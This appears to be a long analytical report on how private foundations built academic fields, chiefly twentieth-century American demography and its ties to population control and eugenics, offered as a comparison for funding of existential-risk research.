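# Academic fields built by foundations, and what they suggest for existential-risk research

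## How a foundation builds a field, and what independence means

During the twentieth century, a few large American foundations paid for the first research centres, fellowships and journals of several academic fields. Much of modern demography began this way, as did area studies (the study of particular world regions) and academic work on nuclear arms control. The foundations usually wanted something done about a problem, such as fast population growth, hunger or the danger of nuclear war. A *foundation-built field* is a research field whose first centres, training places and journals depended mainly on a few private foundations with a purpose in mind. The *founders' aims* are what those first funders wanted the field to achieve in the world. *Field-building* is grantmaking intended to create a lasting community of researchers rather than to produce a particular study.

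Researchers in a field created by a few donors may find it hard to tell those donors that they are wrong. The donors already held a view, which led them to choose the problem and often the first people to work on it. A researcher who comes to disagree may depend on them for a salary. But university customs such as tenure and open publication protect people who disagree, and a growing field may find other sources of money.

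Foundations are proud of this work. In *Philanthropy as Field Builder*, the Rockefeller Foundation says it helped start public health, molecular biology, area studies and public administration, and describes field building as what defines philanthropy. It adds that it could not advance a field alone and needed governments and trained professionals to carry on the work.

### Who decides in a foundation

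A private foundation is a charity that makes grants from a fortune, usually given by one person or family. The IRS, the US tax agency, treats a tax-exempt charity as a private foundation unless it is something else, such as a hospital, a university or an organisation with broad public support. A foundation may not do business with its own major donors. Each year it must pay out roughly 5 percent of the market value of its investments, after subtracting any debt it took on to buy them, so a foundation with $1 billion invested must pay out roughly $50 million a year. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, and a further 100 percent if it has not caught up within 90 days of a formal notice.

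The law places few limits on what a foundation can fund, as long as the purpose is charitable. Hammack and Anheier, in *American Foundations*, point out that foundations do not answer directly to voters or shareholders, and that in almost every state a foundation's board may move funds from one activity to another at any time. This is serious for a field with few other backers, because the trustees who started it can also drop it. A *funder exit* is a decision to stop supporting a field altogether.

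Trustees hold the legal authority, but salaried programme officers usually do the searching for grants. The Joyce Foundation's *Step 3*, a guide for applicants, describes a typical sequence in which an officer checks whether an idea fits the guidelines, may invite a full proposal, and then either declines it or writes a recommendation for the board to vote on. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Application Process*, the sequence begins earlier, when an officer invites someone to draft a proposal that fits a particular programme strategy. The same officer later writes the analysis that the foundation's leaders read. Under the Sloan Foundation's *Grantmaking Strategy*, applicants send a letter of at most two pages and write a full proposal only if the foundation asks for one. Sloan may then consult outside experts, depending on the cost and complexity of the work, but by that stage it has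 already decided that the question is worth asking.

A government research agency divides the work differently. US law requires the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to use peer review, in which other scientists judge a proposal. The NIH's *The Peer Review Process* describes two reviews, one of scientific and technical merit and one of whether the work suits the mission of the institute that would pay. *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most reviewers come from outside the government and that only one of the 26 directors who gave final approval was a political appointee. Officials still choose the broad subjects, but outsiders have a large say in which projects are funded.

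That contrast has weakened. In August 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to treat peer review as advisory and told senior appointees to use their own judgment (White House, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*). *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) described a bill that blocks a wider rule of the same kind until at least 11 December 2026. The White House also dropped a separate plan for more control over NIH grants after senators objected (Roll Call, *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview*, 2026). *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) reported that the plan could return in another form.

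Peer review also puts new fields at a disadvantage. Ian Banks, a science-policy director at an American think tank, told Zhang that review committees are "notoriously conservative" and give lower scores to novel or risky proposals. A subject with no journal and no professors also has few obvious peers to review it. Some private donors look for novel or risky work. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, counts its willingness to fund "weird" or untested ideas among the ways it adds value.

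*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used American tax forms from 2010 to 2019 and found that private giving to research institutions had reached about $30 billion a year, comparable to what the NIH distributes, though donors earmark only 30 to 40 percent of their gifts to universities for research. The largest 200 funders gave 66 percent of the total. Private donors also seem to place their money more narrowly than the state does. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) traced support for work on the gene-editing technique at two groups of American universities, and found that government money was spread widely while philanthropies clustered around specific developments of the tool. A narrow donor is one of many funders in a mature science, but may be paying for every centre in a field that has only three.

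### The tools of field-building

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser reviewed a number of young fields for Open Philanthropy and concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. His review doesn't give a success rate, because he chose cases partly for the availability of good sources, and failed fields probably leave fewer histories.

Conferences usually come first because they are cheap. They give the funder influence over who meets and, sometimes, over what the subject is called. Warren Weaver, who worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, coined the term "molecular biology". According to the foundation, however, the mathematicians who asked it in 1955 to pay for a summer meeting at Dartmouth invented the term "artificial intelligence" for their proposal. The foundation's staff found the subject hard to grasp but still funded the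 meeting.

Fellowships influence who enters a field. A student who spends three years on a paid fellowship in a new subject acquires skills and contacts that are hard to use elsewhere, and may go on to teach the subject for decades. The funder's choice of fellows can therefore affect the field long after the grant ends.

A funder influences a research centre mostly through the choice of its first director, who then hires everybody else. Early centres can also shape what a field teaches. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute of bioethics at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early members of its staff wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did, and instructors could use the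 Georgetown book. Muehlhauser thinks the funders of bioethics did the standard things and "got lucky", because doctors had left the subject open to outsiders.

A donor who funds a professorship has a lasting say over its subject but very little over the opinions of the professors who hold it. The donor can specify a chair in the economics of ageing, for example, and may have some voice in the first appointment. The university makes later appointments, and a professor with tenure can spend thirty years arguing against the donor's view of ageing.

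A journal's editors and referees decide what counts as a contribution, so a funder can influence a field by choosing the first editor or by supporting the centre that publishes the journal. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that opened with substantial Rockefeller money, created the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the leading journal in its field. Professional associations tend to come last and to become independent of their founders soonest. A foundation may pay for the first meetings and so affect who counts as a member, but members then pay dues, elect officers and award the prizes themselves.

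All of these tools also carry prestige, which Hammack and Anheier think can sometimes be worth more than the money. One funder's approval may attract others. Shekhtman and colleagues found that two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another. Some of this overlap must come from funders independently choosing the same famous or nearby universities, so the figure does not measure how often one funder follows another.

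### Project grants, core support and endowments

The form of a gift matters as well as its size. A *project grant* pays for a named piece of work over a fixed period. *Core support* is money an institution may spend as it chooses, whether on rent, salaries between projects, or a question its funder has never thought about. An *endowment* is donated capital that an institution invests, spending only part of the return each year.

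Only an endowment continues to fund a centre after the centre and its donor fall out, but it is very expensive. At a spending rate of 5 percent, a centre that costs $1 million a year needs $20 million of capital, so the donor must give twenty years of grants at once and lose the power to reconsider. Some foundations refuse on principle to fund endowments, including the Sloan Foundation.

Ordinary grants are steadier than their terms suggest. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69 percent of grant relationships continued the following year, and that those that had lasted seven years had a nearly 90 percent chance of continuing for another year. The typical grant amount barely changed over time. A centre in that position can plan ahead, but everyone there knows the donor is still free to stop.

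### Existential-risk studies

*Existential-risk studies* is research on events that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. The field is young. One of its university centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, dates from 2012. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the centre's founders as an astrophysicist, a philosopher and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype. Much of the field's money has come from a few donors who were already worried about these dangers, so the older foundation-built fields are worth comparing with it. One of those donors has made a similar comparison. Muehlhauser, writing for it, chose his cases partly because they resembled early research on the risks of AI.

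### Four tests of independence

A field can be independent in one way and dependent in another, and a single verdict would hide those differences. The four tests below are this report's own.

- **Money:** how much of the field's income still comes from the founders. This is the easiest to count. It can mislead if the founders have given way to a *successor funder*, meaning a government, agency or second donor that takes over the costs, and the successor wants the same things.
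- **Agenda:** who picks the questions. The evidence is in calls for proposals, the names of programmes, and whether anyone works on topics the founders never asked about.
- **Findings:** whether the field has published results that undercut the founders' case. This comes closest to the opening question, but a lack of such results is hard to read, because the founders may simply have been right.
- **Survival:** what happened when the founders left. Nobody can apply this test to a field whose founders are still paying.

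In an invented example, a foundation whose donor believes that traffic noise causes mental illness pays in 1955 for two centres of "noise studies", thirty fellowships and a journal. By 1975 the foundation supplies a tenth of the field's income, and government ministries supply most of the rest. In 1980 it stops funding the field, and both centres stay open. Noise studies therefore passes the tests of money and survival. But the ministries kept the foundation's list of topics, which were how loud the streets are, who lives near them and what kind of wall works best. Nobody has run a study that could have shown noise to be harmless to mental health. The field therefore fails the tests of agenda and findings, though its accounts would not show this.

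### Control, selection and anticipation

One possible reason nobody ran that study is that the foundation forbade it. This would be *control*, where a donor dictates results, for instance by vetoing a publication or threatening to withdraw a grant. People usually mean control when they call research bought. It is the easiest of the possible explanations to document, since it tends to leave contracts, angry letters and resignations.

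In *selection*, the donor picks people who already agree and then leaves them alone. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy Case Study* on the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, shows how far a funder can shape an institution without giving instructions. According to the case study, the head of a small foundation and an associate came up with the idea for the organisation and only ever considered one man as its director. They gave him money without formal restrictions and left most of the important decisions to him. In a field that grew like this, every researcher could truthfully say that no funder had ever interfered.

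*Anticipation* happens when researchers guess what will get funded and propose that. Our noise scholars may have privately doubted the donor's theory but thought that a proposal to test it would waste a month. There is little direct evidence of anticipation, because a proposal that nobody wrote leaves no record. Open Philanthropy says that showing interest in a cause is a major driver of the giving opportunities it can find there. Anticipation could explain this, but so could people who already had plans coming forward once they hear of a willing funder. Something similar to anticipation can happen inside a foundation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, observes in *projects people and processes* that programme officers often recommend the grants they can easily justify to the decision-maker, rather than the ones they think best. Both researchers and officers may be misjudging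 a donor who would have been happy to hear their objections.

These kinds of influence also have different remedies. Tenure or an endowment protects a researcher against control, but does nothing about selection if the donor chose all the professors before the money became permanent. Letting someone else choose, such as a university department or a panel of peers, helps with selection. Anticipation probably weakens most when a field has several funders with different tastes, because researchers can take a proposal that one funder would dislike to another. Peer review does not remove anticipation, since applicants to a government agency also learn what its panels like.

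## Demography: how funders who feared population growth built a science

Demography is the statistical study of human populations, especially births, deaths and migration. Governments had counted their people for centuries, but few people in the United States made a career of studying population in the early 1920s. Frank Notestein, an economist who became one of the field's central figures, recalled in *Reminiscences* (1971) a few officials and scattered academics whose work had little impact. By 1971 the field's American association had about 2,000 members. Much of the field's money in those decades came from donors who believed that some people, usually poor people, were having too many children. Several of these donors also paid for *population control*, deliberate policy to lower birth rates, especially in poor countries.

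### Scripps and Milbank

Edward Scripps, who owned a chain of newspapers, paid for the first research centre. He blamed the poverty he had seen in Asia on overpopulation and feared the same would happen in the United States, according to Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*. In Columbia University's library, he found the sociologist Warren Thompson's doctoral thesis on Thomas Malthus, the English economist who had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Scripps took Thompson to East Asia on his yacht, and in 1922 set up a foundation for population research at Miami University in Ohio.

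Scripps planned a larger endowment, but two deaths in quick succession depleted the estate and left the centre with about $15,000 a year, enough to support Thompson and one colleague, Pascal Whelpton. Contrary to Scripps's fears, they forecast that American population growth would soon slow because birth rates had fallen so far. Scripps had died by then, and the small endowment continued to fund the centre regardless of its forecasts.

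The Milbank Memorial Fund, a public-health charity in New York, became the main sponsor in 1928. Notestein heard from its staff that one trustee, Thomas Cochran of the Morgan bank, had refused to keep voting for health grants unless the Fund took up population and birth control. Kiser recalls in *The Work of the Milbank Memorial Fund in Population Since 1928* that Cochran was a devotee of the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger and worried about unemployment. The Fund's leaders hoped that birth control would mean fewer people born into poverty, but there was little evidence that contraceptives reliably prevented pregnancy, so they paid for research. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, had published the view that the poor had more children partly for biological reasons. After a Milbank-funded study of contraception, he abandoned that view and attributed the difference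 overwhelmingly to birth control, a result the Fund could welcome.

Milbank also paid for most of the field's early institutions. In 1931 it gave $600 for the meeting that founded the Population Association of America. Sanger had obtained the money and expected to become first vice-president, but Frederick Osborn, a retired businessman who had taken up population studies, persuaded the meeting to keep the association scientific and separate from her movement. The association's first journal, *Population Literature*, appeared in 1935. Merchant credits it to Milbank, while Notestein recalls that another private donor paid for one of its two editors.

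Osborn then helped to persuade Princeton University and the Milbank Fund to create the Office of Population Research, which opened in 1936 with Notestein as director. He had a research assistant, a clerk and money for one graduate fellow a year. The university provided the rooms, and the Fund paid for everything else for five years. According to Kiser's accounts, the Fund then stayed on as a minor patron, giving the office $10,000 every year from 1943 to 1970. In total, the Fund spent about $2.75 million on population between 1928 and 1970, or some $64,000 a year.

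Some of this money was meant to promote eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. Its supporters often judged "quality" by race and class. According to Merchant, Milbank wanted fewer births among the poor and larger families in the white middle class. Osborn, who was secretary of the American Eugenics Society for much of the century and later a Milbank trustee, had persuaded the Fund to support research along these lines. The Fund was still giving the society $4,000 a year in 1970. The federal government, the field's other large patron in the 1930s, mostly wanted forecasts for economic planning and did not try to change the birth rate.

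The only explicit censorship Notestein knew of in the field came from an academic. Kiser had written in a chapter for a 1938 government report that differences in family size came mainly from contraception. The professor who chaired the committee cut that passage without telling him, to avoid trouble, although nobody had yet made any. Notestein thought most of the constraints he had seen came from people trying to avoid trouble they expected. The 1938 cut left a record only because Kiser had already written the passage.

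### The theory of the demographic transition

During the Second World War, the League of Nations and then the State Department asked the Princeton office to study other parts of the world. Many countries had no usable census, so the office's demographers needed a theory to fill the gaps in the data. According to *demographic transition theory*, a country's death rate falls before its birth rate as it modernises, and its population grows quickly in between.

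Notestein explained in *Summary of the Demographic Background of Problems of Undeveloped Areas* (1948) that a poor farming society has many deaths and would die out unless its customs also produced many births. A little political order, transport and control of epidemics can reduce deaths quickly, he wrote, without much change in how people live. Births depend on beliefs about marriage and family, which change slowly. In the West, these beliefs changed mainly in cities, where children cost more and people could get ahead without relying on relatives. For example, a hypothetical country with 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people does not grow. If deaths fall to 15 while births stay at 40, its population grows by 2.5 percent a year and doubles in about 28 years. Europe's transition to low birth and death rates took about three centuries, during which the number of people of European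 descent increased about sevenfold.

This theory was fairly reassuring at first. Growth would end by itself, and an industrial economy could support more people at a higher standard of living. The theory also gave little reason to expect much from contraceptives alone. *World Population Problems*, published by the US National Academies, points out that birth rates in some European countries fell well before anyone mass-produced contraceptives. Just before the Second World War, more than half of British couples using birth control still relied on withdrawal.

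### Why Notestein and Davis changed their advice

In 1944 Notestein and Kingsley Davis, his colleague at Princeton, thought that the transition had stalled in much of Asia and that colonial economies were largely to blame. In *Demographic Fact and Policy in India* (1944), Davis argued that the British had reduced deaths by controlling famines and epidemics, while changing village life little. But he thought India had not developed in ways that would make people want fewer children, because foreign interests ran the economy and confined the country largely to producing raw materials. Davis compared fertility in the cities and the countryside from 1891 to 1941 and found that the gap had barely changed, so no decline had begun in the cities. He wanted India to industrialise as quickly and thoroughly as possible. According to Merchant, both men recommended independence and development aid for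 the colonies.

By 1948 Notestein described population growth as a major obstacle to modernisation. He now thought the first task was to learn how to reduce birth rates in a farming society without waiting for cities to grow, and he called for research on simpler contraceptives. His examples of growth without social change were Formosa (now Taiwan), the Philippines, Java and Korea. All four had been under foreign rule before the war, but he no longer included this in his explanation. Davis moved to Columbia University in the same year and began to argue that humanity had outgrown the planet's natural limits.

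Merchant thinks money drove these changes. The Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to the Princeton office in 1944 and immediately became its largest funder. Many of the foundation's trustees also ran large companies or shaped foreign policy, and she argues that its projects abroad served American business. Social scientists connected with the foundation doubted that independence and aid would bring modernisation, and Notestein "likely" revised his view in response. In 1948, Davis began taking research money from the Conservation Foundation, whose head had just written a bestseller about population growth and the environment. Merchant adds that both men still believed development would eventually lower birth rates, but had realised that the philanthropists who could pay for development abroad did not want to.

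The dates fit Merchant's account, but they are much of the evidence for it. She cites two letters from the summer of 1944 in which advisers told a foundation officer about their doubts, but she cites no instruction to Notestein. She also links the foundation's interest to bestsellers of 1948, though it had made its first grant four years earlier.

Davis's 1944 article is harder to fit into her account. Four years before the Conservation Foundation's money, he already wanted a "sociologically intelligent program of fertility control" alongside industrialisation, though he thought birth control alone would probably have no effect. Notestein had been studying contraception since 1932, when he worked for Milbank. Both men were therefore open to birth control before their patrons changed, perhaps partly because Milbank had always favoured it. The larger change was that they stopped blaming foreign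 control of poor countries' economies. A foundation run by businessmen might well have preferred that silence, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. The Philippines became independent in 1946 and India in 1947, so by 1948 it was less useful to recommend ending colonial rule.

Other historians put less weight on the donors. Merchant says that most histories of population control, among which she counts Matthew Connelly's and Alison Bashford's, present it as a response to clear evidence of dangerous growth. In 1971 Notestein similarly thought that great events had changed opinion, including unprecedented growth in poor countries after the war. This doesn't explain his own change very well, because in 1948 he was still warning readers not to assume that Asia's population would grow rapidly, since he expected famine or other catastrophes to hold it back. Dennis Hodgson and Simon Szreter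 are closer to Merchant, who includes them among the historians suggesting that demographers adapted their theories to the needs of population control.

### The Population Council

The Rockefeller Foundation is unlikely to have pushed demographers towards birth control, because it was avoiding the subject. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a trustee and the grandson of its founder, had returned from East Asia worried about population and pressed the foundation to act. In 1948 it sent Notestein and three others on a three-month tour of the region. Notestein was told that soon after they left, the foundation's president consulted Cardinal Spellman, who said he could not approve of an organisation interested in birth control. The board later rejected a small population project in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Notestein heard that the opposition came from John Foster Dulles, the future Secretary of State.

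The staff had reservations too. Some feared that population work might endanger the foundation's health programmes in Catholic countries, and others thought that better farming would do more good. But critics were accusing the foundation of curing people's diseases only to leave them to starve, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and some officers felt a special obligation to work on population. Funding demography at universities was a safe way to do so. Notestein thought that the foundation "sublimated" its interest in birth control by paying for research like his.

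Rockefeller eventually bypassed his own foundation. In June 1952 he sponsored a conference on population at Williamsburg, Virginia, with the National Academy of Sciences, and in November he founded the Population Council. Its official purpose was to support "significant activities in the broad field of population", which could include both demography and birth control. Notestein, who helped establish the Council and became its president in 1959, believed Rockefeller would never have started it if the foundation had been willing to lead.

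At first, Rockefeller's personal gifts were the council's only funding. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, the Ford Foundation and finally the Rockefeller Foundation then joined him. According to Notestein, Osborn, the first executive officer, favoured research and training over campaigning. In its first five years the council gave fellowships to 69 students from 21 countries. It also made regular grants to the American Eugenics Society during Osborn's presidency. In Merchant's view, the council took Milbank's remedy for poverty in the United States, family planning for the poor, and applied it to whole countries.

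### The Coale–Hoover study of India

In 1954 Hugh Moore, who had made a fortune from disposable paper cups, published *The Population Bomb*, a pamphlet warning that population growth abroad would cause poverty, then communist revolutions and finally nuclear war. Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, read it and decided that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would be wasted. The pamphlet was too open about American interests to send to the leaders of those countries, so he asked Notestein for another that would present population control as good for the countries themselves.

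Notestein refused because he had no empirical evidence that rapid population growth prevented economic development. He had asserted something similar in 1948, but by his own account "briefly, even dogmatically", and he would not present it as a finding. Most rich countries had grown considerably in population while becoming rich. Black then arranged for the World Bank to pay the Princeton office to look for the evidence.

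Ansley Coale, a former Milbank fellow at the office, and the economist Edgar Hoover published the result in 1958 as *Population Growth and Economic Development in Low Income Countries*. They chose India, which had good censuses and a government willing to take part, and was important to American Cold War policy. Coale projected its population thirty years ahead under several assumptions about births, and Hoover projected the economy for each one. Their model assumed that families with fewer children would save more and that these savings would fund investment. It also assumed that extra people would increase national income by a smaller percentage than they increased the population. If the birth rate fell by half, projected income per head after thirty years was 40 percent higher than if the birth rate stayed the same.

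A much simpler sum, which is an illustration and not Hoover's model, gives a similar answer. Suppose that a country invests everything it saves, and that it takes $3 of capital to produce an extra $1 of income a year. Then:

growth in income per head ≈ savings rate ÷ capital-output ratio − population growth

With savings of 10 percent and a capital-output ratio of 3, total income grows by 3.33 percent a year. If the population grows by 2.5 percent, income per head rises by 0.83 percent a year, and an income of 100 becomes 128 after thirty years. If the population grows by only 1.5 percent, income per head rises by 1.83 percent a year and reaches 172, which is 34 percent more. The gap follows from the formula's assumption that extra people share the income but do nothing to produce it. The table shows what happens when that assumption or the savings rate changes.

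| Assumption (illustrative) | Income per head with 2.5% population growth | Income per head with 1.5% population growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings stay at 10%, and extra people add nothing to output | 128 | 172 | 34% |
| As above, but smaller families raise savings to 11% | 128 | 190 | 48% |
| Savings stay at 10%, and each extra 1% of people adds 0.5% to output | 149 | 172 | 16% |

If each extra 1 percent of people added a full 1 percent to output, the gap would disappear. A low figure makes some sense over thirty years, because a child born in the tenth year may not start work until the twenty-fifth and mostly adds to costs until then. But a thirty-year simulation stops just as many of those children are beginning to produce. Merchant says nobody in the 1950s knew how population size affected income per head, and the study did not investigate it.

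Even on the study's own assumptions, income per head would rise whether or not births fell, so it did not support Black's belief that rapid growth made loans useless. But the Population Council presented it as if it did, and in 1967 Coale himself cited it as evidence that high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development. Moore brought the study to a presidential commission on military aid, which in 1959 recommended that America help reduce birth rates abroad, but President Eisenhower declined. In 1963 a National Academy of Sciences panel funded by the Population Council mostly repeated the study's results and called on the government to act. According to Merchant, the chemist who organised the panel had decided on that recommendation beforehand. Economists in Latin America were attacking the study by the late 1960s, but by then President Kennedy had offered family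 planning assistance to any country that asked.

### Ford's university centres

The Ford Foundation was slow to take up population work. In *The Population Movement Flourishes*, Harkavy dates its first large grants in the field to 1954 and 1957, both to the Population Council. Harkavy also notes that two senior officers left population out of their reviews of the programme that had made the grants. Ford at first allowed its population money to go only to demography, then also to biomedical research, and eventually to birth control as well. By about 1970 it was spending far more on population than any other foundation.

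In the 1960s Ford began funding university centres modelled on Princeton's, starting with Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina. The centres were interdepartmental, so that sociologists and economists could work together. Notestein points out that the work at Chicago and Michigan had academic origins, in the sociology that William Ogburn and his colleagues taught at Chicago. But he thought that Chicago was the exception in supporting new work, and that most other universities "had to be pushed or bribed".

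At times, half the students at a centre came from abroad. Officially, they came to learn how to count populations in countries without good records. Merchant argues that they also learned to see their countries' difficulties as "population problems" that family planning could solve, and that the funders hoped they would go home and persuade their governments of this. Officials at Ford and the Population Council thought local scientists would have more authority with heads of state than Americans would.

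Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipina statistician, took a doctorate at Chicago on a Population Council fellowship. In 1964 Ford set up a Population Institute at the University of the Philippines and made her its director. Four years later President Marcos appointed her to lead a committee on population. It recommended a national family planning programme, which became law in 1971. The funders did not need to tell her what to conclude, because they had paid for her training and chosen her for the post. Selection by funders usually works this way, though she may have come to the same view without them.

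Demographers from French-speaking countries usually trained in France, where demographers traditionally favoured higher birth rates and generally rejected American ideas about population and development. These countries mostly stayed out of the council's programmes. The French case suggests that a training centre could pass on its country's worries as well as demographic methods, whoever funded it. Governments also did not need American-trained experts to want family planning. India had included it in its first five-year plan before Coale and Hoover began their study, and middle-class politicians in several countries saw it as a way to limit the number of poor people.

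### The surveys of knowledge, attitudes and practices

In the early 1960s the Population Council paid for the development of a cheap plastic intrauterine device (IUD), which a health worker could insert after little training. It prevented pregnancy until someone removed it, so a woman did not have to remember to use it. Some of the council's associates liked this because it gave women less control. "Once the damn thing is in the patient cannot change her mind," one participant remarked at a council conference.

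To promote the IUD, the council started surveys called Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices of Contraception, or KAP. By 1970 demographers had carried out about 400 in at least fifty countries. The interviewers spoke only to women. They asked about children, contraception and how many children the women wanted, and in Merchant's account they also tried to interest them in an IUD. Demographers at Princeton developed methods for estimating national birth and death rates from the answers. This made the surveys scientifically useful in countries with few records, even though their main purpose was to lower the birth rate.

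The question about approval was vague. The interviewer mentioned that couples sometimes "do something to keep from getting pregnant too often" or to limit the size of their families, and asked whether the woman generally approved or disapproved of "their doing this kind of thing". A woman could say yes without wanting an IUD, because she might be thinking of abstinence, a long gap between births, or other people's families.

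Critics at the time complained that the questions came from "foreign experts who know little of the local culture" and that poorly trained interviewers rushed through them with women who could not read. The interviewers were usually local middle-class women, many of whom favoured family planning for the poor. They often had to explain what a question meant and steer respondents towards a usable answer. Some women said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, and others refused, lied or made fun of the questions. Analysts then coded the replies into standard categories, which removed most signs of these problems.

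The council used the results mainly to convince governments. It could not rely on high birth rates, because in much of the world these were only estimates. So it quoted the share of women who approved of family planning and the share who wanted no more children, and presented both as demand that governments ought to meet. The surveys also supported a declaration that access to family planning was a human right, which the council's Bernard Berelson drafted and twelve heads of state signed in 1966.

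Merchant suspects the council meant its surveys to overstate demand, because its leaders expected to find very little. She is inferring a motive, and careless survey design could have produced the same figures. She also thinks real demand was probably higher than the council had expected but almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested.

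## Demography after its founders

The Population Council and its allies had wanted the American government to take up population control, and from 1965 it did, on a scale no foundation could match. Merchant reports in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* that the population budget of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency, grew from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972. Ford claimed to have invested more in population than any other public or private body, but its total was $100 million over sixteen years, according to The New Republic's *More Studies and More People*.

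Merchant gives most of the credit for the increase to Hugh Moore, who had written *The Population Bomb*, and General William Draper, who had chaired Eisenhower's commission on military aid. They bought full-page newspaper advertisements, and two of their associates introduced population bills in Congress. The new funders shared the founders' aims, so moving from a Population Council grant to a USAID contract did not change the purpose of a demographer's funding. From 1966, countries that received American food aid had to work towards feeding themselves, by growing more food, slowing population growth or both. In the Philippines, USAID and a new UN population fund, which the United States largely financed in its early years, paid for most of the family planning programme that Concepcion's committee had recommended.

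### Research grants from the National Institutes of Health

University demographers also received public money from the NIH. NICHD, the NIH's institute for child health and human development, dates its Center for Population Research to August 1968. Around that time, the NIH had committed about $10 million to population research and training. Ford complained that the NIH should spend more on birth control, which suggests that the two did not share all the same priorities.

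NICHD began a programme of grants for university population centres in 1971 and made the first awards, worth $370,000, a year later. By 1998 it was paying twelve centres $7.8 million (NICHD, *Report of the Demographic and Behavioral Sciences Branch Population Centers Review*, 1999). In 2003 it paid sixteen centres about $9.1 million (NICHD, *A Review of the Population Research Infrastructure Program*, 2004), including centres at Princeton and at all four of the universities where Ford had started its own programme.

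To qualify for the usual kind of centre grant, a university needed at least three relevant research grants from the NIH or the National Science Foundation. Its demographers therefore had to persuade panels of other scientists, one project at a time, before the centre could apply. The centre grant then paid for shared services such as computing, libraries and help with applications, so it was narrower than core support. From 1990, old and new centres competed for a fixed number of places, though existing centres rarely faced more than one challenger. In 2001 NICHD replaced the scheme with a more flexible one, meant to encourage new research across disciplines. Competition increased, and the share of applicants who succeeded fell from 42 percent that year to 25 percent in 2003. The numbers are small, however, with only eight universities applying in 2003.

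Officials kept some influence over the agenda. A review panel judged the applications, but NICHD's staff discouraged universities they thought had no chance. The staff also set the size of each award partly by counting the researchers whose work suited the institute's mission.

The centre grants were a small part of a centre's income, averaging 4 percent at nine centres in 2002–03. Other NIH grants supplied 55 percent, the National Science Foundation 6 percent and the universities 4 percent. All other sources, including any foundations, supplied 32 percent, so foundations provided at most that share and probably less.

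Under peer review, demographers no longer had to please Ford, but they still tried to anticipate what reviewers would fund. Researchers who commented on the centre grants for the 1999 review mostly praised them, but one regretted the emphasis in some centres on "research thought in advance to be 'fundable'" because it discouraged wider exploration. This pressure is common in academia, and it probably harms unusual work in general more than it harms dissent from the founders' case.

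### Bucharest, 1974

In the late 1960s, Latin American economists and demographers attacked the Coale–Hoover study of India, on which much of the economic case for family planning rested. They argued that population control could not replace changes in how an economy was organised. The study was weak on this point because it had taken the economy as given and varied only the number of births. The Population Council had helped pay for a UN demographic training centre in Santiago, Chile, in 1957, but the region's scholars were evidently not won over.

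Most of the experts close to the foundations still expected agreement. In May 1973, two dozen of them met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como to discuss foreign aid for family planning. All were men, and only two came from poor countries, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Some were excited about the worldwide consensus they expected from the UN's World Population Conference, due in Bucharest the following year.

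Sweden and the United States had led the drafting of the conference's plan, which would have committed governments to reducing fertility. Delegates added more than 300 amendments, and a majority rejected an American proposal to reduce average family size. In the plan they adopted, delegates supported family planning as a way for couples to have the number of children they wanted, and asked governments to help infertile couples as well. Karan Singh, who represented India, declared that "development is the best contraceptive", a view similar to the one Notestein and Davis had held in 1944.

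The governments' vote is poor evidence about the economics, because many delegates from newly independent countries were objecting to American interference and might have done so however strong the research was. They also did not all oppose lower birth rates at home. By then 125 countries had state family planning programmes, and Merchant notes that India and China made theirs more coercive after the conference, while Peru abandoned its support for population control.

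Feminists at Bucharest complained instead that men with medical or demographic training had designed the programmes and chosen the goal, and that the draft plan treated women mainly as people who had babies. The Australian writer Germaine Greer said the draft ignored that women with no other role open to them would have no reason to stop having children. Others pointed to coerced sterilisation. A feminist clinic might offer the same contraceptives as a population control programme, but its staff would have no reason to object if a woman wanted six children.

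John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the Population Council's founder, surprised the conference by agreeing with much of this. He called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of the subject and for attention to the role of women. His adviser Joan Dunlop was a women's health advocate, and many of the older men in the field were uneasy dealing with her. The Ford Foundation asked David Korten, a Harvard academic, for a paper on what to do next. He advised that economic growth and lower fertility were both "means, not ends". Harkavy, who ran Ford's population programme, thought the conference had helped unsettle donors' general belief that rapid population growth was bad for development.

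### The National Research Council's report of 1986

Researchers were slower to test that belief. According to a National Academies review, the harms of population growth had seemed so obvious that few people studied them, and governments relied on "commonsense impressions". Funders who were already convinced had little reason to pay for such research. But people in any field tend not to investigate what everyone considers obvious, so the lack of research does not prove that donors suppressed the question.

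*Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?* describes Julian Simon, an American economist, as the most prominent scholar to challenge the usual view. Simon's argument was about the long run. When more people use up more of a resource, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute. A larger population also contains more people who might find a way to do so. A thirty-year projection like Coale and Hoover's would miss most of their ideas.

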